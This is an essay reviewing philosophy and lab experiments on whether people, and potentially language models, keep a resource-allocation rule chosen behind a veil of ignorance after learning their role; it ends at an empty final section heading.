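# Whether language models keep the allocation rule they chose once the veil of ignorance is lifted

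## What does it mean to keep a rule after the veil of ignorance is lifted?

The veil of ignorance is a method for choosing principles impartially, in which people choose without knowing which position they will occupy once the principles take effect. The philosopher John Rawls gave it its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's parties know general facts about economics, psychology and society but nothing about their own class, race, gender, talents or convictions, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own circumstances. For example, someone who may turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant has reason to consider a tenancy law from both sides.

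Rawls's agreement is hypothetical, but researchers can stage a small version of it. They ask a participant to choose a rule for dividing some money before anyone has drawn a role, then reveal the role, then ask again or let the participant act. The participant can be a person or a language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in text). After the reveal, the participant may keep the rule, drop it or try to reopen the choice.

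Staging the choice also makes the ignorance real. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) points out that people who write an insurance contract do not know which of them will be unlucky, whereas a person reasoning from behind Rawls's veil knows who he is and has to pretend otherwise. A staged experiment is like the insurance contract, because no participant has a role before the draw. The participant, whether a person or a model, also makes an actual choice of rule and can later keep or break that rule.

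### Two rules and three roles

In this example, a division has three roles. The giver controls the division, the receiver's amount depends on it, and the bystander gets the same amount whatever the giver does. The two available allocation rules are E and K.

| Role | Payoff under E | Payoff under K | Gain from replacing E with K | Gain from replacing K with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | 50 | 90 | +40 | −40 |
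| Receiver | 50 | 30 | −20 | +20 |
| Bystander | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Behind the veil, a participant has a one-in-three chance of each role, so the average payoff is (50 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 46.7 under rule E and (90 + 30 + 40) / 3 = 53.3 under rule K. A participant who cares only about the average payoff picks K. A participant who wants the highest minimum payoff picks E, because the minimum is 40 under E and 30 under K.

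Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about which rule to choose behind the veil. Harsanyi held that a rational chooser with no idea of the odds should treat every position as equally likely and maximise the average. Rawls argued for protecting the worst position when the choice fixes the whole structure of a society and nobody can reverse it. He did not recommend that much caution for ordinary gambles, and a game for a few dozen points is fairly ordinary. Either first choice is therefore defensible, and we can test whether somebody keeps a rule without settling which rule was right.

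Revealing the roles changes how much a model stands to gain from switching rules. A role's temptation is the amount it would gain if the other rule replaced the chosen one. If the model chose E, the temptation is +40 for the giver, −20 for the receiver and 0 for the bystander. If it chose K, the signs reverse, so only the receiver would gain from a switch.

### Agreeing and complying

The compliance problem, as philosophers call it, is the difficulty of getting people to act on terms they have already accepted. David Gauthier (1979) illustrates it in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* with factories that save money by releasing their waste into the air. Each factory suffers from the others' smoke, and together they lose more than they save. They would all do better under an agreement to stop, provided that those who gain most from clean air compensate those who would otherwise lose by the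 deal. But once the agreement exists, each factory would most prefer to keep polluting while the others stop. Gauthier therefore separates the compliance problem from the problem of finding terms that everyone has reason to accept.

He found the second problem in David Hume's "sensible knave", who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". A giver who chose E behind the veil and then pays out under K acts like this knave on a small scale.

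Gauthier thought the knave was wrong. People can bargain their way out of the smoke only if each can expect the rest to keep the bargain. That expectation benefits everyone, so he concluded that keeping a rational bargain is itself rational. He granted that this means revising the usual idea of rationality, on which a rational agent simply gets as much as possible of what it prefers. His conclusion is doubtful because the giver can benefit from others expecting compliance and still take the 90. In *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'*, Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone (2011) raise a related objection to his later work, in which a rational agent freely adopts a lasting disposition to cooperate. They object that the agent somehow cannot drop this disposition when doing so would benefit it, so the theory assumes the binding commitment it set out to explain.

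In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore, by contrast, faults both Rawls and Harsanyi for assuming that a deal made behind the veil commits anybody. He illustrates the problem with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two players each choose dove or hawk. Two doves get 2 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. The players will probably agree to play dove, whether or not they are behind a veil. But hawk gives a player more whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so without enforcement both play hawk and get 1 each. Binmore therefore assumes that people will cheat whenever they can, and he considers an arrangement viable only if it gives nobody a motive to cheat. Such an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is a best reply to what the others are doing.

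By that standard, E fails if the giver decides alone and the game is played once. K passes because the receiver, who would like to leave it, has no move to make, which has little to do with fairness. Binmore's usual remedy is repetition. He explains that if the same players keep meeting, care enough about the future and can watch each other, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what he could secure against the others' worst punishment. In the example, though, a giver who never changes role can secure 90 in every round, so even endless repetition will not sustain E unless the receiver can retaliate, such as by refusing to deal.

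Players may still abandon a rule that passes the test. Repeated games often have many equilibria, and Sacconi and colleagues point out that a rule's fairness behind the veil does not logically guarantee that the other players will follow it afterwards. Each player therefore needs some grounds for predicting what the others will do.

Unlike Binmore, who looks to incentives, Rawls looked to motives. He held that people normally have a "sense of justice", an effective desire to do what justice requires. His "strains of commitment" limit the choice behind the veil. The reference entry *Strains of commitment* (2015) explains that the parties must reject any principle they could not willingly live by once they know their place, and that choosing one anyway would be bad faith.

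Binmore dismisses the "natural duty" to comply, on which Rawls also relied, as an invented enforcer. Experiments can test whether people have such a motive, and not all of the human evidence supports Binmore. In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi found that players in an exclusion game, where some can shut others out of the money, were likely to comply if they had helped choose the rule from behind a veil.

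### Four responses to the reveal

Suppose a participant chose E and then drew the role of giver. In the simplest case, the giver takes 50, hands over 50 and, if asked, still calls E the right rule. This giver shows both endorsement (saying that a rule is right, or voting for it) and compliance (acting as the rule requires when another action is available), but a participant can show one without the other.

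The giver may stop endorsing the agreed rule but still follow it. For example, they may decide on reflection that K is better, citing its higher total (160 against 140), and still divide the money equally because that was the agreement. The change of mind may be self-serving, but it may also be sincere, as some people judge chances before a draw by a different idea of fairness than results after it.

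In the reverse case, reneging, the giver takes 90 and hands over 30 without the others' consent, but may still praise E. Hume's knave does not object to the general rule, since he benefits when other people keep it. A questionnaire about which rule is fair would show no change in this giver's answer.

A giver can also renegotiate by saying openly that K would be preferable, asking the others to agree, and paying out under E until they do. The receiver would lose 20 under K, so it has no selfish reason to agree unless the giver offers a side payment. The giver would gain 40, so any transfer of more than 20 and less than 40 leaves both better off than under E. With a transfer of 30, each ends up with 60, and the bystander still has 40. It would be odd to score this as a betrayal of fairness, even though the giver has abandoned the rule it chose.

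In Rawls's account the agreement is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the parties therefore cannot take a chance on risky principles in the hope of renegotiating if things turn out badly for them. The same issue arises in staged experiments, where a participant who expects a second vote may treat the first as provisional, choosing K for its higher average and planning to argue for E after a bad draw. Such a participant never committed to K, so switching to E does not break a commitment.

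Only the giver divides the money, so only the giver can renege. The receiver and the bystander can change what they endorse and propose new terms.

### When keeping a rule is evidence of anything

A giver who chose K and sticks with it collects 90 instead of 50, whether out of principle or simply to get the larger sum. The same two explanations fit a receiver who stands by E. They predict different behaviour only when the chosen rule gives the participant the smaller sum, which in the example means a giver who chose E or a receiver who chose K. Since the receiver has nothing to carry out, only the giver who chose E can be observed complying at a cost.

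Participants who care only about their own average payoff choose K at the start, so few of them become givers who agreed to E and could break that agreement. The givers who do face the 40-point temptation have already shown some caution, or some taste for equality, by choosing E. If most of them keep the rule, that is good evidence about participants like them but weaker evidence about the others.

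Participants can also switch rules for reasons other than self-interest. The bystander gets 40 whichever rule it chooses, so its own payoff can't be what makes it switch. The cause must be something else: second thoughts, concern for one of the others, the wording of the second question or, with a language model, the randomness in how it generates an answer. All of these can affect givers too, so only the amount by which their switching rate exceeds the bystanders' looks self-serving.

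### What experiments on language models cover so far

No published experiment appears to have a language model choose a rule without knowing its role, then receive a lasting role and choose or act again in it. The closest is *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer for groups of AI agents. The original experiment had 34 groups of five students. Each student made four practice choices among principles of income distribution, and after each choice a random draw put the student in one of five income classes. This lifted the veil only briefly, because the next practice choice came with a new draw. In these rounds, students therefore did not have to stand by a principle while holding a known and lasting position.

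Other work bears on only one part of the sequence, how models respond to a given division. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how models and people judged whether a share was acceptable. The models ranked notions of fairness in the same order as people did but were stricter. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a relaxed standard, while advanced reasoning models almost never did. The criterion a model applied also depended on how the researchers posed the decision. This complicates any two-stage test, because telling a model its role changes the question. The findings don't show whether a model would keep a rule it had picked before it knew its role.

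## Do people still favour the rule once they know their position?

In several experiments on people, participants chose or rated a rule for sharing money, learned their own position, and could then give a different answer. They had not promised to keep to the rule, so their answers measure only whether they endorsed it.

Some researchers asked people the same question before and after they learned their position, to see who changed their mind. Others compared people who chose behind a veil with a separate group who knew their position when they chose. This second method measures the veil's average effect on choices, but it can't show whether a particular person would drop a rule after learning their position.

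### Choosing again once the payoffs are known

In *Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance* (Becchetti, Degli Antoni and colleagues, 2011), people chose a criterion for dividing a sum of money and could revise their choice once they knew what each criterion would pay. *Allocation criteria under task performance* (Becchetti, Degli Antoni and colleagues, 2011) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, which involved 265 undergraduates at the University of Milano-Bicocca.

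A group of about 15 students had €210 to share, or €14 a head, and seven criteria to choose from. One was an equal split. Three divided the money in proportion to a random number (luck), the amount of data a student copied into a file (effort), or the student's score on puzzles from intelligence tests (talent). The other three split 30% of the money equally, which guaranteed everyone €4.20, and divided the rest by luck, effort or talent. The researchers call any criterion that splits some or all of the money equally "protection".

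The 87 students in the main treatment were stakeholders, meaning that their own money depended on the criterion. They first read about the tasks and picked a criterion. Then they did the tasks, the computer drew the random numbers, and each student saw everybody's payoffs under every criterion. They could then confirm their choice or change it. Only one player's choice, picked at random, would count, so every student had some reason to take the choice seriously.

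Behind the veil, students tended to favour rewarding talent on top of a guaranteed minimum. Once they knew the payoffs, far fewer chose this, and most students chose or switched to the criterion that paid them best. That majority seems to include another 59 students who chose only once, already knowing the payoffs, so it isn't strictly the share who switched.

The researchers also estimated the effect of timing for stakeholders and spectators combined, where spectators divided money among other people. Students were about 28 percentage points more likely to choose some form of protection before they saw the payoffs than afterwards, and about 18 points less likely to choose pure luck. A student who has just drawn a 95 out of 100 has an obvious reason to favour luck, but the estimate also includes the spectators, who had no such reason.

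The 59 students who chose only once were about 15 points less likely to choose protection than stakeholders making their second choice. We would expect this gap if some people stick to what they first picked behind the veil, but the standard error is about 10 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### A veil that leaks

The students in Milan did not know their payoffs when they first chose, but they could guess which criterion would favour them. Somebody who has always been good at puzzles, for example, can guess that a talent criterion will pay well. The researchers therefore asked 42 of the stakeholders to predict, for each criterion, how many of the others would do better than they would. Two-thirds had chosen, behind the veil, the criterion on which they expected to do relatively well, though the fraction is rough because the sample is small.

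Suppose a student chooses the talent criterion because she expects to come near the top, then comes eleventh and switches to the equal split. She wanted as much money as possible both times, and only her information changed. Her first choice wasn't impartial, so she didn't abandon an impartial choice by switching. Another student who makes the same forecast and turns out to be right will keep the talent criterion and look principled.

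Some of the two-thirds may also have had other reasons for liking their criterion. People who are good at puzzles may believe that talent deserves a reward, and their predictions aren't enough to distinguish that belief from self-interest. Assigning roles at random after the choice avoids this problem.

### Preferences that follow the draw

Vuletich, Gray and Payne (2023), in *People's Preferences for Inequality Respond Instantly to Changes in Status*, assigned positions through a game of chance, so participants could not predict their position from their own abilities. Across two experiments, 138 people voted on how to distribute rewards, first behind a veil and then after learning their status. Their status kept changing over five rounds, which gave 690 observations and let the researchers follow the same person as their status rose and fell.

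Behind the veil, people preferred some inequality in favour of the top. Once they learned their status, those at the top were satisfied with this arrangement, while those at the bottom wanted more equality. As with rule K in the earlier example, only those at the bottom had something to gain by changing the arrangement, so their response doesn't show that they had weaker principles.

People's preferences changed again when a new draw changed their status, which self-interest explains better than learning does. Someone who lands at the bottom might learn what inequality is like and sincerely prefer more equality from then on, but that preference should last after their status improves. Even so, people whose position changes every round may treat each vote as a request for that round rather than a considered view about how to run a society.

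Votes also split more sharply by status as inequality grew, and people in low positions were especially likely to demand more equality. Temptation would produce this pattern, because a wider gap gives each side more to gain or lose. People might also object more strongly to larger inequalities on principle, but that alone would not explain why votes split by status.

### People with nothing to gain

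The Milan experiment also had 60 spectators, who chose a criterion for dividing other people's money both before and after they saw what those people would get under each criterion.

The clearest sign that spectators changed their minds is that the gap between men's and women's choices narrowed. Behind the veil, women chose protection more often than men, whether or not their own money was at stake. Among stakeholders, for example, 46% of women and 19% of men chose talent with a guaranteed minimum. After the payoffs were known, this gap disappeared among stakeholders and shrank among spectators. Becchetti and colleagues describe it as disappearing in both groups, but their own test for spectators still gives a p-value of 0.032, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

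The researchers suggest that women may dislike inequality in general and may have found less of it than they had feared when they saw the real payoffs. Stakeholders could have reconsidered for the same reason, so some of their switching may also have been sincere. The regressions in *Allocation criteria under task performance* estimate the effects of timing and of having a stake separately, so they don't show how much more the stakeholders switched than the spectators.

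Spectators can also be biased when they have no money at stake. *Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants proposed how to divide a sum among three stakeholders in each of 12 rounds. The stakeholders' starting amounts always averaged 40 units of experimental currency, but they ranged from complete equality to 0, 20 and 100. The stakeholders saw the three amounts without knowing which was their own. Half of the spectators held a low, middle or high position of their own and knew which it was. The other half, the detached observers, received 40 units in every round. No spectator could earn anything from the division they proposed.

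In *Whose Impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) found that detached observers proposed significantly fairer redistributions than either the veiled stakeholders or the spectators who had a position. Attitudes to risk partly explain why the veiled stakeholders' proposals were less equal. The spectators who had a position tended to favour stakeholders in the same position, which surprised the researchers because the spectators gained nothing by it.

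These comparisons are all between groups. Nobody chose first without a position and then with one, so we don't know how much any one spectator's view would have changed if she had learned that she was at the bottom. But the experiment does give us a reason to be careful with bystanders. The bystander in the earlier example is much like a detached observer, but if it also had something in common with the receiver, such as a low starting income, fellow feeling might move it towards the rule that favours the receiver. Its switch rate would then be a poor baseline for judging the giver's.

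### Whether the veil makes a choice last

Rawls expected people to keep endorsing what they had chosen behind the veil once they learned their positions. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this online with a game about harvesting trees. Each participant held one of four positions, from badly placed to well placed, and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the better-off. One group chose before learning their position and the other afterwards. After the round, everyone received a new position at random and said which principle they would choose if they played again.

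The informative cases are participants whose first choice helped them but would now leave them without help. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil repeated that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Among those who had chosen the largest total, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the group that had known their position repeated it.

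The gap between 66% and 30% probably overstates how much the veil strengthens people's commitment. To count towards the 30%, participants had to be badly placed, know it, and choose to help the badly placed. Many people would do that out of self-interest and switch once it no longer benefited them. Nobody behind the veil could choose the principle for that reason, so those who chose it were more likely to care about fairness or to be cautious. The veil may therefore have mostly affected which people chose the principle, with little effect on how firmly they held it.

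Participants' written reasons fit this reading. Among the 96 people in the second study who had chosen behind the veil and now had a motive to switch, those who had mentioned fairness when explaining their choice had almost five times the odds of repeating it. In smaller studies, the researchers found no clear difference between the veil group and the other group when they told participants that the other players were computer programs, or when they labelled the principles "A" and "B". The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping their principle.

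### Working under the rule

The participants in these experiments had little time to become dissatisfied with a rule. *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1990) tested whether taxpayers would turn against a principle that had seemed fair before they earned anything. Participants worked, earned money, and then gained or lost by redistribution.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports the results in full. Participants corrected mistakes in texts over three periods. A floor principle guaranteed everyone a minimum income by taxing the higher earners and transferring the money to the lower earners. The experimenters imposed this principle on 50 participants, while the other 85 were in groups that had discussed and chosen it themselves.

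Participants ranked the floor principle first both before and after the work, and they became more confident in their rankings. Among those who rated their satisfaction both before the first task and after the last, the average rose by 0.02 points for taxpayers, from about 4.0, and by 0.14 for recipients, from about 3.6. Individual satisfaction may have changed more than this, because rises and falls cancel out in an average.

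This looks like the opposite of the result in Milan, where most students chose the criterion that paid them most. Financial stakes could explain much of the contrast, since students in Milan could earn more by changing the criterion, while taxpayers paid the same tax however satisfied they said they were. Discussion may also have mattered. The Milan students chose individually, whereas 85 of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants had debated the question in a group.

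How much people worked is a less direct sign of support, but it is harder to fake. People often worry that redistribution weakens the incentive to work, and a participant who resented the principle could easily have stopped trying.

| Participants | Corrections in first period | Corrections in last period |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients, group chose the principle | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients, experimenters imposed it | 3.20 | 3.05 |
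| Taxpayers, group chose the principle | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxpayers, experimenters imposed it | 7.52 | 8.17 |

Recipients whose group had chosen the principle corrected almost 50% more mistakes at the end than at the start, while those working under an imposed principle corrected slightly fewer. The taxpayers' output rose by a similar amount whether or not their group had chosen. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that group spirit from the discussion can't explain the recipients' improvement, because it should have had an effect immediately, but the groups started at similar levels. Their argument is reasonable, but there were only 38 recipients in the groups that chose and 21 in the groups that did not.

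Agreeing with the principle also seems to have mattered. Some participants preferred a different principle from the one their group adopted or received. In the first period they corrected about as many mistakes as the participants who agreed with their group's principle, but by the last period they averaged 5.0 corrections, compared with 6.9. The researchers recorded these preferences before the work began, so a bad experience of the work can't have caused the disagreement. However, participants who came to dislike the principle could complain or work less, but they couldn't keep their earnings out of the redistribution.

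## Do people carry out a rule they agreed to before knowing their role?

In some experiments, participants agree behind the veil on a rule for dividing money. Those who then draw a strong position can either pay out what they agreed or take more. In the main experiments of this kind, about 40% to 70% of them kept the agreement.

### The exclusion game

Faillo and colleagues used the exclusion game, in which three active players and one powerless player share 60 tokens worth €0.50 each. Each active player separately claims 15, 18 or 20 tokens and receives that amount. The powerless player gets whatever remains, from 15 tokens if all three claim 15 to nothing if all three claim 20.

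An active player's claim does not affect what the other active players receive. Raising a claim from 15 to 20 earns the player €2.50 and takes the same amount from the powerless player, whatever the other two active players do. So no active player needs to claim 20 in self-defence, whereas a player in the Prisoners' Dilemma might choose hawk for fear of meeting another hawk.

The 332 students, in Milan and Trento, each took part in one of four versions. In the baseline version, they just played the game. In the agreement version, groups of four first voted on a rule without knowing their roles. They could choose (15, 15, 15, 15), (18, 18, 18, 6) or (20, 20, 20, 0), where the last number is the powerless player's share. A group that did not reach unanimity within ten rounds would receive only a €3 show-up fee. The computer then assigned the roles at random, and the active players made their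 claims without being bound by the vote.

Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of each of the four roles expects 15 tokens on average under any of these rules, so the equal split removes all the risk without lowering the expected payoff. All 69 groups that voted reached an agreement, and 63 of them chose the equal split. More than 70% of players voted for it in the first round. Some of the others may have agreed to it just to reach the second stage, since a player who intends to claim 20 anyway loses nothing by voting for equality, so the unanimous votes don't show that everyone endorsed the rule.

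The vote still changed what people did. In the baseline version, about 74% of active players claimed 20 tokens and fewer than 5% claimed 15. After an agreement, 37% claimed 20 and 46% claimed 15, though half of the active players broke the agreement. Of the 18 groups in the agreement version, 17 had chosen the equal split, so nearly everyone who complied gave up €2.50 to do so.

In the other two versions, one active player from each group moved to a different group after the vote. This player, the outsider, learned which rule the new group had chosen. In one of these, the players who stayed knew nothing about the outsider's old agreement. In the other, they knew which rule the outsider's old group had chosen, and it was usually the same as their own.

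| Version | Active players | Followed the group's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group unchanged | 54 | 27 (50%) |
| Outsider's old rule unknown: players who stayed | 44 | 17 (39%) |
| Outsider's old rule unknown: outsiders | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Outsider's old rule known: players who stayed | 58 | 29 (50%) |
| Outsider's old rule known: outsiders | 29 | 9 (31%) |

Faillo and colleagues conclude that people keep a rule when they know that the others took part in the same agreement, and that agreeing to an identical rule in another group is not enough. The compliance figures support this weakly. In the two outsider versions together, 64 of 153 players (42%) complied. That is 8 percentage points lower than in the unchanged groups, but the standard error of the difference is also about 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Players who stayed and knew the outsider's old rule complied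 exactly as often as players in unchanged groups. The researchers' regressions provide better evidence, suggesting that players in groups with an outsider were less likely to expect the others to comply.

In an earlier version of the game, people kept to the agreed rule more often when they could not gain by breaking it. Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi (2025) summarise this 2010 experiment, in which two active players and one powerless player shared €12, in *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice*. Of the 64 participants who had agreed on an equal split, 43 (67%) kept to it. Of the 30 who had agreed that the active players should take half each and leave the third player nothing, 29 kept to it, but they were already getting the most they could claim.

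### A preference for keeping fair agreements

Faillo and colleagues use the conformity-preference model, which Grimalda and Sacconi proposed in 2005, to explain why someone would give up €2.50 for an anonymous stranger because of a vote that nobody enforces. In this model, people want money, but they also want to act on a fair principle they have agreed to. The second motive applies only if they took part in the agreement and expect the others to keep it. The model is an attempt to put Rawls's idea of a sense of justice into a form that economists can test.

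With slightly simplified symbols, the formula for a player's overall satisfaction, V, is:

V = U + λF, where F = (1 + f)(1 + g)

U is the player's material payoff and λ is the weight the player gives to conforming. F depends on the agreed principle, T, which scores an outcome by multiplying the players' gains. For a fixed sum, this product is highest when everyone gets the same amount.

The term f measures how far the player's own choice falls short of the principle, given what the player expects the others to do:

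f = (T − Tmax) / (Tmax − Tmin)

Here T is the score the player's choice would produce, and Tmax and Tmin are the highest and lowest scores the player could produce. The term f is 0 for full conformity and −1 for the least possible conformity. The term g is the same measure for the other player, and it depends on what the first player expects the other to do and on what the first player thinks the other expects in return. Because the formula multiplies the two brackets, F is zero if either f or g is −1, and then only money matters.

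The formula describes two players, but we can apply it to the exclusion game by treating the other two active players as one. Suppose that a player expects both of them to claim 15, and thinks that they expect her to claim 15 too. Then g = 0, and her options are:

| Her claim | Product of the four payoffs | F | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 50,625 | 1 | 15 + λ |
| 18 | 18 × 15 × 15 × 12 = 48,600 | 0.64 | 18 + 0.64λ |
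| 20 | 20 × 15 × 15 × 10 = 45,000 | 0 | 20 |

She claims 20 if λ is below about 3.1 tokens, 18 if it is between 3.1 and 8.3, and 15 if it is above 8.3. She complies fully only if conforming is worth more to her than the five tokens she gives up, because claiming 18 gets her most of the extra money while keeping much of the satisfaction of being fair. About 17% of active players in the agreement version did claim 18, although a few may have been in the one group that had agreed on that rule. If she expects the other two to claim 20, then g = −1, and she claims 20 however large λ is.

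To test the part about expectations, Faillo and colleagues asked players what they thought the others had claimed, expected of them, and considered right. They paid for accurate answers to the first two questions. When players thought the others would do one thing but that the others considered another right, their own claims tended to match what they thought the others would do. Once the researchers took expectations into account, having made an agreement had no further significant effect on claims. This fits the idea that agreements work by making people confident that others will comply.

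However, players answered these questions after making their claims, and someone who has just taken 20 tokens has a motive to believe that everybody does. The researchers' statistical test found no sign that claims had influenced expectations, but it relies on assumptions about how the two are related. An experiment that varied what players knew about other people's behaviour before they chose would be more convincing.

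### Agreements about earned money

The tokens in the exclusion game were a gift from the experimenters. People may be less willing to share money they have worked for, particularly if they can tell themselves they deserve it. *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 236 students in Granada.

The students worked in pairs, earning one token for each word they turned into number codes. A random draw gave one member of each pair ten minutes to work and the other member six. Afterwards, each member decided how to divide the pair's total, and the computer picked one of the two decisions to carry out. Members could apply one of five rules or ask for any percentage of the total, including all of it.

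In two of the three versions, the pair had to agree on one of the rules before either knew who would get more time. As in the exclusion game, the agreement was not binding. Just under 58% of students in these versions agreed on what the researchers call the liberal egalitarian rule, which corrects for the luck of the draw but still rewards work. Each person keeps what they produce in the first six minutes, and the pair splits whatever the person given more time produces in the last four.

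For example, suppose the student with ten minutes codes 60 words, 40 in the first six minutes and 20 in the last four, while the other student codes 40. Under the agreed rule, each gets 50 tokens. If both kept what they had produced, the luckier student would get 60 and could easily defend that claim. If the computer picks a student who asked for everything, that student gets all 100.

Overall, 60% of those who had made an agreement kept it. About 40% of students in the agreement versions ended up choosing the liberal egalitarian rule, compared with 16% in the version without an agreement. Few of those who broke the agreement asked for the whole amount. Only 4% of students in one agreement version and 8% in the other did so, compared with 14% without an agreement.

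The researchers found no significant difference in compliance between students with ten minutes and those with six. They take this as a sign that people comply on principle, since the students with ten minutes gave up part of their own output under the liberal egalitarian rule. But their estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error larger than the estimated effect, so they could have missed a large difference. Students with six minutes could also gain by reneging, because they too could ask for everything.

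How the pairs reached their agreement made more difference. In one version, they bargained by selecting rules on a screen until their choices matched, and 49% complied. In the other, they had five minutes to discuss the rules in an anonymous chat, without threats or offers of side payments, and 71% complied. Chatting let students give each other reasons for a rule, which may have strengthened their commitment to it. They may also have felt closer to their partner or that they had given their word. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

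Those who chatted were also more likely to expect compliance, and once the researchers took expectations into account, the difference between the two versions was no longer significant. The expectations themselves fit the conformity-preference model only in part. The percentages that Degli Antoni and colleagues report imply the following pattern among the 156 students who made agreements:

| Expectation | Kept the agreement (93 students) | Broke it (63 students) |
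|---|---|---|
| My partner will comply | 77% | 60% |
| My partner expects me to comply | 90% | 49% |

Most of the students who broke their agreement thought that their partner would keep it. Expecting others to comply is therefore not enough to make people comply, so they must also differ in how much they care about conforming. The original model allows for this by giving each person their own λ. The version in Cecchini Manara and colleagues assumes that everyone in a society has the same λ, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Another 21 students complied although they expected their partner not to, and the model gives them little or no reason to do so.

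The second row shows a larger gap than the first. When the researchers put both expectations into the same regression, only the belief about what the partner expected predicted compliance. A simpler explanation would be that people feel guilty about letting others down. Someone with this motive would keep an unfair agreement as readily as a fair one if the other person was counting on it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need agreements that nobody considers fair and that people would gain by breaking.

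### Imagining an agreement instead of making one

Rawls's own agreement is hypothetical. In *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020) tested whether reasoning behind a veil affects behaviour without an actual agreement. They used the same coding task and gave participants six or ten minutes to do it.

Half of the 160 students did the task and then said what percentage of the pair's total they wanted. The other half first spent two minutes considering what percentage they should claim, before they knew how much time they would get for the task. They knew this answer was not binding, and after the task they could confirm or change it.

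| Average claim | Given six minutes | Given ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No veil, after the task | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Veil, before learning their time | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Veil, after the task | 74.0% | 85.75% |

Students with ten minutes who had considered the question behind the veil claimed about 8 points more than those who had not, although Marcon and colleagues had expected the veil to make them more generous. They also claimed about 6 points more than they had before learning of their luck, while the students with six minutes hardly changed their claims.

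The lucky students moved in a self-serving direction, but they had not started from a fair rule. Behind the veil, students already wanted about three-quarters of the money on average. Marcon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students reached a fair conclusion and failed to act on it, or found the veil irrelevant from the start. The claims students made behind the veil suggest the second explanation. The veil hid how much time each student would have, but students still knew that the percentage was for themselves, so asking for 75% was selfish whichever time limit they drew. A fuller veil would also have hidden which of the two people would receive the larger share.

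An actual agreement removes this problem, because a partner is unlikely to accept a proposal that gives the proposer most of the money. *Distributive Justice in the Lab* (Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo, 2020) reports another experiment with earned money, which compared people who considered the question alone behind the veil with people who reached an agreement. The paper concludes that an actual agreement is necessary for people to settle on a fair rule and comply with it in significant numbers.

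Agreement may not be necessary for people to keep a rule. In the tree-harvesting game of Weidinger and colleagues, participants chose alone behind the veil, and most of those who chose to help the worst-off kept that choice even when it no longer suited them, though no money was at stake. The case that agreement is needed is stronger when people can take real money from someone else. Agreeing gives them a particular person to let down and some reason to think that this person will comply too.

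### Being watched and being forced

In all these experiments people decided anonymously, so those who complied did so without anyone they knew watching. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues studied what people do when they can also hide a broken rule from themselves. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), they had each participant assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person they would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The researchers told participants in the instructions that most people think it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and supplied a coin.

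About half of the participants flipped the coin. A fair coin should have given roughly half of them the better task, but about 90% of those who flipped took it for themselves. That excess is too large to be luck, even in a small group, so some of them must have ignored the result, flipped again or decided afterwards what heads meant. These participants chose a fair procedure before they knew who would benefit, then overrode it when it went against them. If the researchers had recorded only who flipped the coin, they would have greatly overestimated how many people were fair.

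In a follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues sat some participants in front of a mirror. Those who flipped the coin there gave themselves the better task only about half the time, as expected by chance. The result was still private, but the mirror probably made people more aware that their behavior fell short of the standard they had accepted. This suggests that they could follow the standard when it was harder to deceive themselves.

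Being watched by neighbours has less straightforward effects. In *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, Barr and Genicot (2008) had villagers choose between gambles with real money. Before gambling, the villagers could form groups that would share all their winnings equally. Equal sharing is attractive to someone who does not yet know whether they will win, just as an equal rule is attractive behind a veil of ignorance. Once the gambles are over, winners would keep more money by leaving the group, which would leave less for the losers.

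The researchers varied whether members could leave. In one version, the experimenter enforced the sharing, so nobody could leave. In another, members could leave secretly after seeing the result of their own gamble. In a third, they could leave, but the others would know. Villagers shared less risk when the experimenter did not enforce the agreement, but they sometimes shared more when they could leave secretly than when the others would know. Barr (2003), in *Risk pooling and limited commitment*, had reported the same pattern among 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages.

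Villagers may have shared more when they could cheat in secret because they first had to decide whether to join a group, and the threat of exposure can put people off joining. Barr and Genicot suggest that punishing a neighbour also harms those who do it, or that people's preferences change between making an agreement and carrying it out. A villager who suspects that she will want to leave after a win might join a group if she could leave in secret, but stay out if leaving would mean a public quarrel. Public exposure could therefore make members more likely to comply and still reduce total sharing.

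For the same reason, the amount of sharing depends on how many people join as well as how many stay, so it is not a compliance rate. Those who join without enforcement may be people who already intend to share. Enforcement gives cautious people a reason to join, because they no longer have to trust the winners, but it also makes it impossible to learn which winners would have shared voluntarily.

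## When is a change of rule consistent with the original principle?

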